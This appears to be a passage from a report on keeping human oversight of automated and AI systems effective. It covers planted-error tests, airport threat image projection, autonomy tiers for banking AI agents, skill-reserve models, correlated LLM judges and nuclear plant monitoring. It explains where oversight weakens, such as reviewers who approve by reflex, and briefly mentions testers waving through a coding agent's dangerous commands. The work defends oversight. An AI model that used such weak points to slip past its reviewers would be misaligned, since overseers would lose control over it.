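| Vigilance | The reviewer meets planted faults and varying reliability | Share of planted faults caught over time; override rate against the machine's measured error rate | Staged test and routine records |
| Organisational independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the machine | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Documents |
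| Authority to halt | A tested stop works before the harm is done | Time to halt in exercises; log of drills | Staged test |

Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This holds only over a long enough period, because a reviewer who handles 500 cases from a machine that errs once in a thousand has a 61% chance of seeing no errors. Organisations have to work out how many errors each reviewer should have seen before drawing conclusions from a lack of overrides. Ghanem sets no pass marks for the indicators and reports no experiment with them, so they are a reasoned proposal that still needs testing.

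### Planted threats at the airport

Airports have used one such test, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years. A security screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag for a few seconds and decides whether a colleague should search it. Real bombs almost never turn up, so an airport cannot use them to learn whether its screeners would notice one. Instead, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners look for dangerous objects rather than a machine's mistakes, but they too must find something rare among many harmless cases.

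*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, by Hofer and Schwaninger, describes software that shows screeners a message when they find a planted threat or fail to report it in time. The software also shows a message when a screener raises an alarm over a bag in which it planted nothing, so staff know to treat the alarm as real.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of projected threats, and that earlier studies found detection rates of about 80% to 90%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before they resume screening.

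The hit rate on its own can mislead, because a screener who sends every bag for a search will find every planted threat. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes: the screener can find a threat, miss one, raise a false alarm or correctly clear a harmless bag. A hit rate uses only the first two. If two screeners both find 88% of threats but one stops 5% of harmless bags and the other stops 20%, the first is much better at telling them apart. (The sensitivity index d' combines both rates into one score.)

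Airports can also use these data to check their working practices. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel dissertation, reports that little is known about how their performance changes over such a period. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a security-research newsletter, describes a study of projected threats at airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, the hit rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. A busy checkpoint might therefore need to relieve screeners sooner than a quiet one.

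### Threats that look planted

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object was in an impossible position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or because no attacker would have put it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags.

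Such images should be easier to spot than a real weapon, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since people who find more projected threats also do better in a separate certification test. They recommend projecting more threats into bags but still projecting some into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking at trays. One weakness of the study is that the raters had seldom or never seen a real bomb on an X-ray, so they had to guess what a realistic one would look like.

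CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets* is more critical of planted images. It says that if they do not resemble real threats, screeners have to look for two sets of objects instead of one, which can make them worse at finding either. It also says that short bursts of test images, spaced further apart, work just as well as images scattered at random. Bursts could therefore suit an organisation that cannot easily mix test cases into live work.

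### When the screeners know the tester

Projected images test only the person at the screen. To test the whole checkpoint, someone has to carry a prohibited item through it. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used to run about 6,500 of these tests a year, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Staff at each airport organised the tests and recruited people to play the passengers.

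TSA then hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had with the local testers. Officials suspected that the screeners had often known when a local test was under way. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise. One small airport resorted to new hires, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the contractor's results with the airports, but the earlier pass rates had probably made the checkpoints look better than they were.

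In 2015, investigators working for the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general took mock explosives and weapons through checkpoints at dozens of US airports. Screeners missed them in more than 95% of cases, according to Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist*. This result is hard to compare with the 88% hit rate, which came from a European airport and from images on a screen. GAO also points out that the investigators were testing the equipment and procedures as well as the staff. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat a projection score as a measure of how secure a checkpoint is.

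TSA also had trouble keeping the tests running. Software problems on new X-ray machines forced it to switch off image projection for an extended period at some airports, so nobody was testing the screeners who used them. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no projection results in fiscal year 2013, and headquarters had no process for checking who had reported. According to a GAO follow-up, TSA issued a directive and a handbook in October 2016 after GAO recommended complete reporting. GAO (2014) had already found that TSA required checkpoint drills with mock explosives but did not enforce the requirement.

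Changes to a test can also look like changes in the people who take it. TSA uses projection results to revise its library of images, for instance by replacing a threat that almost everyone finds with a harder one. Harder images give screeners better practice, but they can lower the hit rate even when the screeners are as good as before. In TSA's annual proficiency review, the share of screeners who passed at the first attempt dipped in 2010 and rose again in 2015. TSA officials attributed the dip to stricter scoring after TSA staff took over from a contractor, and the rise to changes such as practice runs and shorter quarterly sessions. To follow a trend, an organisation could keep a small, secret set of test cases unchanged and replace the rest.

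### Why planted errors can be too easy

A team that reviews a machine's work has a further reason to be careful with planted errors. Because people and machines tend to fail on the same hard cases, errors that someone has planted without regard to difficulty will be easier to find than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that measures this:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of the machine's own errors that reviewers miss}}{\text{share of independently planted errors that reviewers miss}}$$

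If $R$ is 1, the planted errors are a fair substitute for the machine's. If it is higher, the test makes reviewers look better than they are. In a made-up example, half of all cases are easy and half are hard. The machine errs in 1% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones, and reviewers miss 10% of the errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. If planted errors were spread evenly over all cases, reviewers would miss 30% of them. But nine in ten of the machine's own errors are in hard cases, so reviewers miss 46% of the machine's errors overall, and $R$ is about 1.5.

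The test gives a more accurate result when the planted errors are ones the machine has actually made, which an audit can supply. Ghanem recommends measuring $R$ again whenever the model changes, and separately for each type of fault. Reviewers might share the machine's blind spots on one type but not on another. A test can still cover only the types of error that someone has thought of or already found.

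Chance makes it hard to measure how well one person catches errors. A reviewer who finds 16 of 20 planted errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, an organisation needs about 200 planted errors before the fall and 200 after it. A reviewer who sees one planted error each working day would take around ten months to see 200. Ten reviewers together would see that many in a month, but if one of them had stopped looking, their average might not reveal it.

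Planted errors also improve the performance they are meant to measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation in which people watched several surveillance camera feeds for two hours. They missed about 45% of threats when there were two, and 25% when there were 25. This effect is a benefit if the planting continues all year. If an organisation plants errors only during an annual test week, the results will overstate how well its reviewers perform during the rest of the year.

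### Approval on paper and in practice

Planted errors can also help establish how autonomous a system is in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks keep a standard record for each AI agent, stating how much it does alone, where it may work, what it may do and what limits apply to it. The record uses five tiers of autonomy, from T0 for a tool that only makes suggestions to T4 for an agent that acts without anyone's approval at the time. At T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task and a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

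To claim T2, a bank needs logs showing that reviewers take time over their approvals, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. Software that requires someone to click "approve" is not enough. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 regardless of its settings, and it has become more autonomous without anyone at the bank deciding that it should.

The lower standing may still be too generous. An agent designed for T3 is built, at least in principle, to call for help when it needs it. An agent designed for T2 may have no such function because its designers expected a person to look at every step, so if that person has stopped looking, neither safeguard is working.

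Because logs alone can't prove that a review was careful, Hsu and colleagues also suggest "habituation testing". The bank occasionally inserts materially wrong proposals, blocks them from taking effect, and measures how often reviewers catch them. Hsu and colleagues also suggest sampling the quality of reviews and checking what the approval screen displays, since a reviewer who sees "approve transfer" has less to go on than one who sees the amount and a warning that the payee is new. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands from a coding agent was a similar test. Hsu and colleagues set no pass mark, but a team with that score could hardly claim that its approvals were substantive.

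### Working without the machine's answer

The colonoscopy studies measured doctors' skill with the aid switched off, and an employer can test its staff the same way on randomly chosen days. As in the studies, the results need to be compared with an earlier record or a fixed standard.

People know when the aid is off, so they may concentrate less, as the Polish doctors perhaps did, or try harder because they feel they are being tested. Turning the aid off also raises an ethical problem if it really helps, because some patients go without it. Testing people on old cases with known answers avoids this ethical problem, and TSA's proficiency review includes an image test of this kind, held away from the checkpoint. But a test measures what people can do when they are trying, which may be much more than they do in routine work.

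A less disruptive method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. If the right answers later become known, the organisation can tell whether reviewers missed errors because they lacked skill or because they deferred to the machine. Suppose the machine was wrong in 50 cases. The reviewers' own answers were right in 40 of them, but after seeing the machine's answer they kept the right one in only 25. A manager who knew only that they caught half of the errors might send them for training, but 15 of the 25 errors they missed were in cases they had judged correctly before seeing the machine's answer.

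The same records can be used to measure the benefit of the machine's advice, by counting the cases in which it led reviewers to correct their own mistakes. Ghanem cites research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied on a machine less when they had to commit to their own answer first, so the method may protect reviewers' judgement as well as measure it.

A reviewer's first answer, given before seeing the machine's, is informative only if they take it seriously. Reviewers who expect the machine's answer in ten seconds may enter anything to get past the screen, and would then appear less skilled than they are. The method also takes time. A radiologist can decide whether to recall a patient before seeing a risk score, but a programmer cannot write their own version of everything an agent produces, so in programming the method may be practical only for a small random sample of decisions.

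### Takeovers and stops

When a machine runs by itself and hands over to a person if it fails, the organisation can stage the failure in a simulator or on harmless work. Hsu and colleagues would record whether the machine signalled for help at the right point, and how long the person took to respond and to gain competent control. They would also record what information the person received, whether the machine preserved the state of the work, and what it did during the delay.

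A person can notice a problem or respond to it quickly without being in control. Most of the Boeing 747 pilots, for instance, noticed the faulty altimeter and followed it anyway. Or suppose an agent performs 20 actions a minute, and the person accepts the handover after 10 seconds but needs three minutes to understand the situation. Unless the agent pauses, it can perform 60 actions before anyone is really in charge. Exercises should vary the failure, since practice with a few familiar ones did not seem to help the 747 pilots.

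A stop drill measures how long it takes to halt the machine, which by Ghanem's standard must happen before the consequences do. The result depends heavily on when the clock starts. Suppose a payment agent stops five seconds after the command, and payments become final after ten minutes. A drill that begins when a supervisor says "stop" will pass easily. But if the operator needs six minutes to notice that payments are going astray and four more to reach the manager who can authorise a stop, the first of those payments will be final before the agent stops. The drill should therefore start with the first sign of trouble and end only when tasks already in progress, and any other agents that the first one started, have stopped too.

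Willingness to stop the machine is harder to test, because everyone in a drill has permission to stop it. The employer might learn more from past cases where someone stopped the machine and turned out to be wrong. If those people were criticised for lost output, a fast time in the drill is weak evidence that staff would stop the machine during normal work.

### Working to the test

All of these measures become less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number rather than the work. Reviewers can meet a minimum override rate by overriding correct decisions, and a minimum approval time by leaving the window open longer. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but reviewers who lose pay or status for each miss have a strong reason to tell one another what the planted errors look like. In the US, a screener who fails a covert test has to leave that duty at once and retrain, which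 may help explain why screeners find out about the tests.

The organisation can report catch rates together with false-alarm rates, so that nobody gains by flagging everything, and assign the testing to people who are not accountable for the results. Ghanem advises keeping test sets confidential and changing them regularly. Hsu and colleagues want protections for staff and safeguards against using the results to punish them. A bad result may still call for retraining or a different division of work.

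Tests also take up reviewers' time, which is already short. If a team re-examines 5% of its decisions and plants errors equal to another 1%, it has about 6% more work. A reviewer who was busy 90% of the time is then busy 95% of the time, and in the simple queueing model used earlier for insurance claims, the average wait for a decision roughly doubles. An organisation that adds tests without adding staff could therefore weaken the control it is trying to measure.

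The largest gap in the evidence is whether good scores predict good performance in real emergencies. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether tests of complacency predict how people respond to unusual cases in operation. Organisations can partly check this by comparing each reviewer's score on planted errors with the number of real errors that later audits find in the work they approved. If the reviewers with the best scores let through as many real errors as everyone else, the test is not measuring control.

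## How much unaided skill to hold in reserve

A manager who learns that the team catches half of the planted errors with the automated checker switched off still has to decide whether half is enough. That depends on how much harm the errors would do, how long the checker might be out of action, how fast the team's skill fades and how soon help could arrive. Gan and Gan combine these factors in a model of the reserve, the unaided skill an organisation keeps for when its automated checks fail. In their example, a company's staff review changes to important software with help from an automated analysis service. If the service goes down, the software still needs changing, and company policy requires experienced staff to check the changes themselves.

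### A score that takes false alarms into account

The model measures detection with the sensitivity index d'. Imagine that every case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Correct cases vary around one average and errors vary around a higher one, with the same bell-shaped spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. It is 0 for someone who is guessing, and an organisation can calculate it from two test results:

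$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ turns a percentage into the point on the bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so $z(50\%)$ is 0. Similarly, $z(84\%)$ is about 1 and $z(5\%)$ is −1.645. The two airport screeners who each found 88% of threats, but stopped 5% and 20% of harmless bags, would score 2.82 and 2.02.

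Scores from different sources of evidence do not simply add up, but their squares do if the sources are independent. Say a reviewer scores $d_1$ and an automated checker scores $d_2$, and each gives a reading with a spread of 1. On average, an error raises the reviewer's reading by $d_1$ and the checker's by $d_2$. Now multiply the readings by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and add them. An error raises the total by $w_1d_1 + w_2d_2$. The random variation partly cancels out, which leaves the total with a spread of only $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$. The combined score is therefore

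$$d' = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

This is highest when each source's weight is proportional to its own score. Putting $w_1 = d_1$ and $w_2 = d_2$ into the formula gives

$$d'^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2$$

Gan and Gan therefore measure skill in units of $d'^2$. A team's total skill consists of the baseline people would have without specialist training, the skill that training and practice have added, and the checker's contribution.

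In their worked example, reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct cases throughout.

| | Errors caught | d' | d'² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without specialist training | 12.6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained reviewers, no checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Target: 90% without the checker | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

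The reviewers' skill of 2.71 includes a baseline of 0.25, so 2.46 comes from training and practice. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, they would need a total of 8.56, with 8.31 from training and practice, or about 3.4 times what they have now.

### People combine evidence badly

The sum of squares is the best a person and a checker could achieve together, and real people fall well short of it. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), people judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. On some trials, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. People scored about 2 alone and the aid scored 3, so an ideal combination would have scored about 3.6. Across three experiments, people with the aid fell 1.0 short of that ideal. They would have done better by leaving every decision to whichever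 of the two was more accurate, which was usually the aid.

In units of $d'^2$, the aid could have added 9 but added less than 3. Its errors were random, so the shortfall cannot be due to people and the aid finding the same images hard. People made poor use of the advice, and it made no difference whether the aid also reported how strong its evidence was. The task was artificial, and professionals who know their checker may do better. An organisation can find out by scoring the checker alone on the same test cases and comparing the result with what the checker adds to the reviewers' score, as Gan and Gan suggest.

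Collecting the two judgements separately avoids some of this waste. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with having a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person settle any disagreement. The separate judgements produced better results. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, this method gets 89.6% of cases right. It needs a second person for 32% of cases, but it keeps people practising without the AI's answer.

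### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Extra skill is worth less to an organisation when its checker is already very good. If the trained reviewers in the example gain one more unit of skill, detection with their present checker rises from 91.1% to 93.5%, or about 23 more errors caught in every 1,000. With a much better checker, it rises from 99.6% to 99.7%, or about one more error in 1,000. The extra unit costs the same in both cases. It would still be very useful if the checker failed, raising unaided detection from 50% to 61%, but the checker works most of the time.

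Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that takes all of this into account. It chooses how much practice and training to pay for to minimise the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. Without practice or training, it loses 15% of its skill each period. The checker is down 20% of the time, in interruptions that last about eight periods on average. The table shows what happens when each of three different checkers fails after working for a long time.

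| Checker's own d'² | Routine work kept for practice | Skill from training and practice | Caught with the checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice and only a little training. When the checker fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and bears the full consequences of its errors, but it accepts a weak reserve because it does better on average. Over a long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During interruptions, though, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the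 other organisation.

The simulated staff recover quickly because training starts at once and takes effect in the next period. In a job that takes a year to learn, they would stay near 21.5% for much longer.

The result can fail when a team is allowed very few false alarms. The team then has to be almost certain before it flags anything, so a little evidence doesn't help, and each further piece can help more than the last. A better checker may then make skill more valuable. In the model, this can happen only if the permitted false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%. Even below that rate, the result holds if the checker and people without specialist training would together catch at least half of the errors.

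It also depends on people adding something while the checker works. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model a firm whose workers' skill is worth preserving as a fallback for when the AI fails. In their model, the fallback becomes less necessary if the AI fails less often, but not if it only does better work while running. That fits an operator who takes over only when the autopilot disconnects, whereas Gan and Gan's model fits a reviewer who shares the checking every day. The firm in *Managing the Human Fallback* has a further reason to hold back, because workers can take their skill to another employer.

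*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* offers slight support for the idea that skill and a diagnostic aid can replace each other. Certified screeners had an average detection score of 2.31, and novices had 1.32. The aid improved the novices' scores but not the certified screeners', though the difference in benefit narrowly missed statistical significance. The study did not follow anyone long enough to see whether their skill changed.

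A better machine could also weaken the reserve by making its overseers harder to motivate. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI systems gets harder and more expensive as the systems become more reliable. Gan and Gan's model leaves out motivation, so an organisation could end up with a weaker reserve than the model predicts.

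### Skill that lasts until help arrives

An organisation cannot count training that it has yet to start as part of its reserve. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 whenever the checker is down, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to make four decisions before new training takes effect. If it starts at exactly 1, it has 0.90 for the second decision, 0.81 for the third and 0.729 for the fourth. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with $1/0.9^3$, or about 1.372. In general, if $K^*$ is the skill it needs, $q$ the share that survives each period and $L$ the number of decisions to cover, the starting stock must satisfy

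$$K_{\text{start}} \geq \frac{K^*}{q^{L-1}}$$

The reviewers who needed 8.31 to catch 90% of errors unaided would therefore have to start with about 11.4, over 4.5 times what they have.

Training already under way reduces the starting stock of skill needed if it finishes in time. If trainees add 0.1 in each period after the checker fails, they exactly replace what the others lose, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. If one larger class instead adds 0.3 just before the fourth decision, the third decision becomes the hardest to cover, and the organisation needs a starting stock of $1/0.9^2$, or about 1.235. A better class would not reduce this amount, because it would still finish after the third decision.

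The formula probably sets the requirement too high for some workplaces, because checking by hand during the interruption is itself practice. Gan and Gan acknowledge that such practice would lower the requirement. The practice would help most where reviewers soon learn whether they were right.

The 10% loss is an invented figure, and real rates vary widely. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students a year after an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. With almost no practice in between, the students had kept 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their improvement in quality ratings. If they lost skill at a constant rate, they lost between 2% and 4% a month. A 10% loss would then take roughly two and a half to five months, and four such periods would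 take roughly ten months to a year and a half.

These figures may exaggerate the loss, since the students had warmed up before the earlier tests but not before this one. When they repeated the task after a break of about five minutes, their speed returned to its level after the course, but their quality ratings did not. People who have lost a skill may therefore need far less training than beginners, a difference that Gan and Gan's model does not include. For some tasks, a short refresher at the start of an interruption could replace part of the reserve.

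*The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a model of forgetting to data from four fields and finds forgetting rates that differ by a factor of about 25, with aviation skills fading slowly and exam knowledge quickly. The fits cover periods from single sessions to months, which may explain part of the spread. One fit assumes that the fall in Polish doctors' unaided detection was due to forgetting, which the Polish study could not establish. Still, an organisation shouldn't borrow a rate from another profession.

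The rate of loss may not be constant either. According to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, people tend to forget a lot at first and the rest more slowly. This matters if an organisation tests its staff only once a year. Suppose they retain 28% of a skill after 12 months without practice. A steady loss of 10% a month fits that result and leaves 73% after three months, but a curve that falls steeply and then flattens can fit it equally well and leave only about 50%. On the second curve, covering the same four monthly decisions requires a starting stock of nearly 2 instead of 1.372. Retesting some people after one month and others after three would show which curve is closer.

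### The lowest average loss or a guaranteed minimum

The simulated organisation with the best checker was minimising its average loss, which gives little weight to rare events. If interruptions became rarer, it would keep even less skill in reserve, although a missed error would do just as much harm. With a guaranteed minimum, the organisation instead commits to catching, say, at least 50% of errors whenever the checker is down, however rarely that happens.

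Such a guarantee can add fairly little to costs. In the simulation, the lowest cost per period is 1.835 with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the intermediate one and 0.701 with the best. Guaranteeing 50% detection adds nothing to the first two, because those organisations already hold enough skill. It adds 0.106, or about 15%, to the third, bringing it to 0.807. An organisation could therefore use the best checker, provide the guarantee and still have costs a third lower than with the intermediate checker. The exact figures depend on invented costs, but they show that an organisation can keep a good reserve of skill without turning down a good checker.

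With a minimum, the organisation also doesn't have to estimate how likely an interruption is, which may be hard to tell from its own records. Average uptime is a poor guide, because two checkers can both be down 20% of the time, one for single periods at random and the other for long stretches. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, if interruptions occur at random, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 whether or not the checker is working. If they come in long stretches, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation then has good reason to train people during an interruption, but by then training may come too late for the first decisions.

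Some organisations also bear only part of the harm they cause. One that bears 30% keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46 with the intermediate checker, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. Legal liability could correct that, but even an organisation that pays for all its errors may choose a reserve too weak for the people it affects. A guaranteed minimum makes most sense where one missed error can do serious, irreversible harm. For errors that are easy to correct later, minimising average loss is usually a reasonable aim.

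### Getting through an interruption with less skill

An organisation can also reduce the skill it needs, most easily by accepting more false alarms for a while. If the reviewers in the worked example may flag 20% of correct cases instead of 5%, the share of errors they catch without the checker rises from 50.0% to 78.9%. At the organisation with the best checker, detection at the moment of failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. The skill needed for 90% detection falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But every 1,000 correct cases then produce 200 false alarms instead of 50, when the reviewers have already lost their automated help.

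A second automated checker can take over if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. The UK's air traffic service had a backup for the software that processes flight plans, but both failed on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on or near the route, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, share the code DVL. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut down, as its designers intended, to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup then received the same flight plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

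AI checkers from different companies can also fail together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges they are worth is

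$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is equivalent to about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

A panel's effective number measures how much independent evidence it provides but does not predict how accurate its majority vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies. An organisation choosing a backup should therefore consider both the backup's overall accuracy and how well it does on the cases that the main checker gets wrong.

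If neither people nor a backup can check the work well enough, the organisation can delay decisions or suspend the service. When its software failed in 2023, the air traffic service limited departures to match the rate at which staff could enter flight plans by hand. They could enter only about 60 an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times. The main control centre had seven terminals for manual entry. A second centre also had terminals, but its staff had not learned to enter complete plans. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

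The limits on departures could not delay aircraft already flying, or those leaving from airports outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. An organisation that plans to rely on delay still needs enough skilled people to handle cases that cannot be delayed.

### Measuring skill precisely enough

Gan and Gan's simulation results all follow from parameters they chose for illustration, so an organisation using the reserve formula has to supply its own target, rate of loss and training delay. It can choose the target and take the delay from its records of how long trainees take to become competent, but the rate of loss is much harder to measure.

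A test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases estimates d' with a standard error of about 0.25. For the reviewers who catch 50% of errors, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 31% to 69%, which is precise enough to show that they are nowhere near 90%. But the standard error of $d'^2$ is about 0.8, and the reviewers would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice, so one retest after one period could easily miss the loss. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 cuts the standard error of d' to 0.16, because false alarms are so infrequent that 100 correct cases give only a rough estimate of their rate. Correct cases are also usually easier to collect than errors. Pooling results across a team or waiting longer between tests also helps.

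The test has to include the kinds of error and case that people would face during an interruption. A checker sometimes fails because the work has changed beyond what it can handle, which leaves people with unfamiliar cases too. A good score on last year's familiar cases would then overstate the reserve. Such a failure may go unnoticed at first, so Gan and Gan also recommend testing the checker regularly on new cases from current work. Like any test with planted errors, the model covers only the kinds of error that the organisation has specified in advance.

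Gan and Gan propose testing whether better checkers weaken reserves by introducing a checker to teams in random order and measuring everyone's unaided detection before and after. Some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If unaided skill held steady despite less practice, or if modest training preserved it, their warning about better checkers would matter much less for that kind of work. The reserve formula would still apply, because it requires only that skill fades and that training takes time, whether or not the checker affects either.

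## What rules require after approval

In some sectors, regulators require organisations to keep checking their people and machines. The rules differ in whether the checks cover only the machine or also its supervisors, how often they take place, who sees the results, and what happens after a failure.

| Rules | Machine or people? | How often? | Who sees the results? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
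| US nuclear plants | Both, with each operator tested individually | Minimum shifts every quarter, an operating test every year | The plant, and the regulator through inspections or on request | Extra training before the operator returns to duty |
| US airlines | Both, with each pilot tested individually | Landings every 90 days, a check every year for captains | The airline, and the regulator through inspections | The pilot stops flying until they pass |
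| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the machine | Throughout its life, at no fixed interval | The provider; authorities hear of risks and serious incidents | The user suspends the system, or an authority withdraws it |
| Data protection, EU and UK | Whether people really take part in decisions | No fixed interval | The organisation, and the regulator if it investigates | The decision counts as fully automated and may be unlawful |
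| Automated vehicles, UN and UK | The car, and whether the driver is ready to take over | Continuously | The manufacturer and the approval authority | A software update, or loss of approval |
| Algorithmic trading, EU and US | The algorithms and the firm's controls; in the EU also staff skills | Every year | Senior management, and authorities on request | Repairs, fines or loss of authorisation |

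### Nuclear power: keeping a validation true

Before a new US nuclear plant opens, its owner has to show that people can run it from the control room. The main evidence is integrated system validation, in which crews work through normal and abnormal scenarios under realistic conditions while observers check their workload and how well they perform critical actions. Like the Swedish trial, it tests one group of people at one time.

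The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) is written for the staff who review applications. It divides human factors engineering into 12 elements. An early one is the allocation of functions to people and automatic systems, and the last, in chapter 13, is human performance monitoring. The plant needs a monitoring programme that starts when it first loads fuel and continues throughout its life, so that the conclusions of the validation "remain valid with time". The NRC wants enough evidence to be reasonably confident that people have kept the skills their training requires, but it does not intend plants to repeat the full validation.

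The programme has to cover four requirements. First, people must still be able to use the design effectively, including when the control room works with local control stations and support centres. Second, changes to displays, procedures or training must not worsen performance, for instance by interfering with habits operators have learned. Third, operators must still complete important actions within time and performance limits. Fourth, the plant must maintain the level of performance established in validation.

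Under Chapter 13, plants should track trends as well as passes and failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators have 10 minutes to isolate a leak and crews took 6 minutes on average in the validation. In the next three annual exercises, they average 6.5, 7.2 and 8.1 minutes. These averages are all within the limit, so a record of passes might show nothing wrong. But if the average keeps rising by 0.9 minutes a year, it will exceed the limit in a little over two years, and the slower crews will exceed it sooner. Plants should detect and correct such a decline before it compromises safety, and the chapter suggests using the simulator exercises that operators already do in periodic training.

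A plant can put most effort into the actions that matter most for safety. It can also keep costs down by building the monitoring into its existing training and its system for finding and fixing problems. When an emergency is impossible to stage or measure, the plant should use whatever information comes closest to performance under real conditions.

When performance falls, the plant has to work out why. It should consider how serious the failure was, the circumstances, and whether it was isolated or could have a wider cause. One crew that is slow to isolate the leak may need practice, but if every crew became slower after a display update, the plant probably needs to change the displays. For significant failures, the programme has to identify the cause, set out corrective action to prevent a repeat, make sure it is carried out, and follow the trend afterwards.

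This chapter is a good account of how to monitor people after approval, but it is only guidance. The NRC notes that only laws, regulations, licences and orders are legally binding. The chapter sets no pass marks and no interval between measurements. It covers skill and time closely but has little on whether operators stay alert through a quiet night or feel free to shut the reactor down. It also doesn't mention revisiting the function allocation when corrective action fails, although the plant may need to automate a task that a crew can no longer do in time. A plant submits only its plan for the programme. The NRC does not expect a report of results, because its inspectors will see the plant's problem-solving system during routine visits.

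### What operators do to keep their licences

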